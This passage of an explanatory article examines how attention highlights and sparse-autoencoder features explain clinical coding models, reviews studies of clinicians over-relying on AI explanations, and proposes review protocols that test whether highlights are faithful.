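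The removal tests also gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues divided the fall in the most probable code's probability by the total change in the probabilities of all other codes, so a higher ratio means a more precise effect. Removing the L1 features of the highlighted tokens gave a ratio of 0.326, barely better than the 0.316 from removing the tokens' whole vectors. When they kept only the features, the model's top probability fell by 0.143 for L1 and 0.462 for SPINE, but it hardly changed with random patterns. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions about how to interpret the vectors.

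### A second layer of interpretation

The name of a feature is an interpretation. The paper's appendix lists the strongest tokens for the wound-healing feature in the earlier dictionary, which Wu and colleagues later replaced because they considered it poorly trained. "Dehiscence" (a wound coming open) is first at 0.277, and "wound" and "breakdown" are also near the top. But "sex" (0.274), "service" (0.274) and "name" (0.272), which are standard headings in a discharge summary, score almost as high as "wound".

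The model may store information about the whole note at these headings, in which case the label "failure of wound healing" could still be right. But seven of the eleven codes shown for the feature concern the chest, including incision of the chest wall and inflammation of the space between the lungs, so "complications of chest surgery" would fit at least as well. The eleven also don't include 998.59, the code for the wound infection that the feature was supposed to explain.

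Another feature was strongest in words about food, fluids, stomach emptying and collapsed lungs, and raising it made the code for acidosis (too much acid in the blood) more probable. Wu and colleagues call the feature interpretable and describe acidosis as a complication that can lead to gastric emptying. A physician could also point out that a collapsed lung can cause acidosis, or that losing stomach acid through vomiting causes the opposite. With four themes to choose from, a reader would easily find some connection to the code.

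Sparse autoencoders can suggest what an odd highlight might mean, but the suggestion needs to be tested. In the case of "and", a researcher could keep the word but replace the nearby text about the wound with something unrelated, such as a sentence about diet. If the wound-healing feature in "and" disappears and the code's probability falls, the word's vector was probably encoding the meaning of the nearby text. If the feature stays strong, its label is probably wrong, or the information comes from further away.

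### How persuasive explanations affect experts

Inventing a reason for a highlight wastes some of a reviewer's effort, but it may lead a coder to approve a wrong code. The best clinical evidence on this comes from other tasks. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI model that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the round, the advice came with no explanation, a heatmap over the image, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

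Written explanations led participants to rely on the AI too much, though adding a heatmap reduced the problem. When the AI was wrong, explanations with *correct* information did the most to make participants agree with it. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists had rated its explanations highly.

Highlights in a hospital note are correct in a narrow sense, because the words are in the note. A persuasive highlight for a wrong code therefore resembles the misleading cases in the X-ray study. However, the participants in that study weren't specialist radiologists. Their over-reliance also came from written explanations, so the result applies more directly to systems that write out their reasons than to attention highlights.

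*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. Because this figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, it doesn't show that the explanations themselves reduced accuracy.

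Studies with clinical coders are smaller and more encouraging. In the study by You and colleagues, coders worked without help, with codes suggested by a model that gave no evidence, and with codes suggested by another model that also gave supporting sentences. Compared with no help, the system that gave evidence improved novices' accuracy by 8.65% and their speed by 34.15%. For coders with two to five years' experience, the gains were 3.35% and 37.38%. The coders also reported that evidence made them trust the system more and tolerate its mistakes better, even when the evidence was wrong, because they could see what had caused the mistakes. This tolerance has a drawback, because coders are supposed to catch mistakes, and the study doesn't report how often they accepted a wrong code because of its evidence.

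*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine coders in a Chinese hospital coded the same ten records. Some used a full system with heatmaps, an adjustable threshold and similar past cases, some saw only the model's predictions, and some worked by hand. Both kinds of assistance cut coding time by about 30–40%. The full system gave better precision and recall than predictions alone but was slightly slower.

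Gao and colleagues didn't test the heatmaps separately, so the benefit could have come from the past cases or the threshold. The study also had only nine coders across three systems and three levels of experience, or about one person per combination. Interns improved the most but still did worse than the model alone. Over-trust probably doesn't explain this, because an intern who accepted every suggestion would have matched the model. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the interns' limited knowledge of coding.

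*Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (2024), a randomised crossover trial, found a significant time saving only for complex notes and no significant gain in accuracy. Motzfeldt and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the questions for future research on coding.

A hospital can measure the effect of highlights by showing coders the same kinds of suggestions with and without them. Suppose that 72 of 100 suggested codes are right. Without highlights, coders accept 90% of the right codes and 30% of the wrong ones. With highlights, they accept 95% and 45%. They would reject about 4 right codes instead of 7, but approve about 13 wrong ones instead of 8. A study that measured only speed and overall agreement could easily miss the increase in wrong codes approved.

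### The case for keeping highlights

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods can't deliver what people expect of them in medicine. They recommend thorough testing of the model, including on outside data, as a more direct route to the same goals, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. For a coding model, this means that good accuracy on another hospital's notes is a better reason to trust it than highlights that look sensible.

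Other critics worry about the effect on the reader. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who say after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. This criticism applies only partly to attention weights, because they are part of the model's calculation, but it does apply to any explanation a reader adds, such as "the model noticed that the patient was taking an antiviral".

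Coders can arguably benefit from a highlight without understanding the model. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations rarely make people and AI together better than either alone, unless they help the person verify the answer. A highlight can help with this if it takes the coder to the right line of a 1,500-word note. The coder can then read the line and apply the coding rules, even if the model based its code on something else.

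This defence works only if the coder reads the passage and checks whether the rest of the note contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell correct output from incorrect output. It favours safeguards such as links to identified sources and a visible measure of uncertainty. In a coding system, clicking the highlight could open the full passage, and the label could be "check this passage" instead of "reason for this code".

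### Making reviewers commit before they see the answer

Work cited in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) suggests that people rely less blindly on AI if they have to think about a case before seeing its output. Researchers can likewise ask reviewers to think about a case before showing them the highlights.

The simplest way is to hide the code. Reviewers see only the highlighted words and choose from five codes, for example the model's code, two close relatives and two unrelated codes from the same note. They then learn the model's code, see the passage and give their usual rating. For the odd words in this section, a reviewer might guess as follows:

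| Highlight on its own | Likely guess | Model's or study's code |
|---|---|---|
| acyclovir | A herpes infection of some kind | Shingles |
| ACE | Hypertension or heart failure | Hypertension |
| anxiety | Anxiety disorder | Depressive disorder |
| artery systolic pressure is | High pressure in the lung arteries | Systolic heart failure |
| and | None | Postoperative wound infection |

Suppose reviewers guess 45 of 100 codes correctly from the highlighted words alone, but accept 70 of the highlights once they know the code and see the passage. At least 25 acceptances depended on information that wasn't in the highlighted words. The study should report this number next to the acceptance rate. A wrong guess shows only that the words don't identify the code by themselves, not that the highlight is unfaithful.

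Reviewers should also write down the evidence they expect for each code before they see any highlights. For shingles, a coder might list "shingles", "herpes zoster" and "zoster" as direct evidence, and "acyclovir" and "painful rash on one side" as hints that don't justify the code. If the model then highlights "acyclovir", the coder has already classed it as a hint. If an unexpected highlight is a good synonym that the coder forgot, the coder can add it to the list, marked as a late addition, and researchers can report the results with and without such additions.

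Finally, the researchers should decide what would count as a failure, both for single highlights and for the whole review. Each explanation of an odd highlight should come with an edit to the note that could prove it wrong. For example, one explanation might be that the model uses acyclovir as a sign of shingles only when the drug is treating an infection. To test this, the researchers can edit the note so that a transplant patient is taking acyclovir as prevention. If the probability of the shingles code stays above the model's threshold, the explanation is wrong. An explanation like "the model understands antiviral treatment" is too vague to test this way.

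The review plan might treat the highlights as inadequate overall if reviewers correctly guess fewer than half of the codes, or if they accept more than 20% of the highlights shown with a deliberately wrong code. The exact limits matter less than setting them before anyone sees the results. The rating form also needs an "unexplained" option, and cases marked that way should still count in the total. Without that option, a reviewer who sees "and" highlighted for a wound infection has to either make up a reason for it or reject a highlight that may accurately show what the model used.
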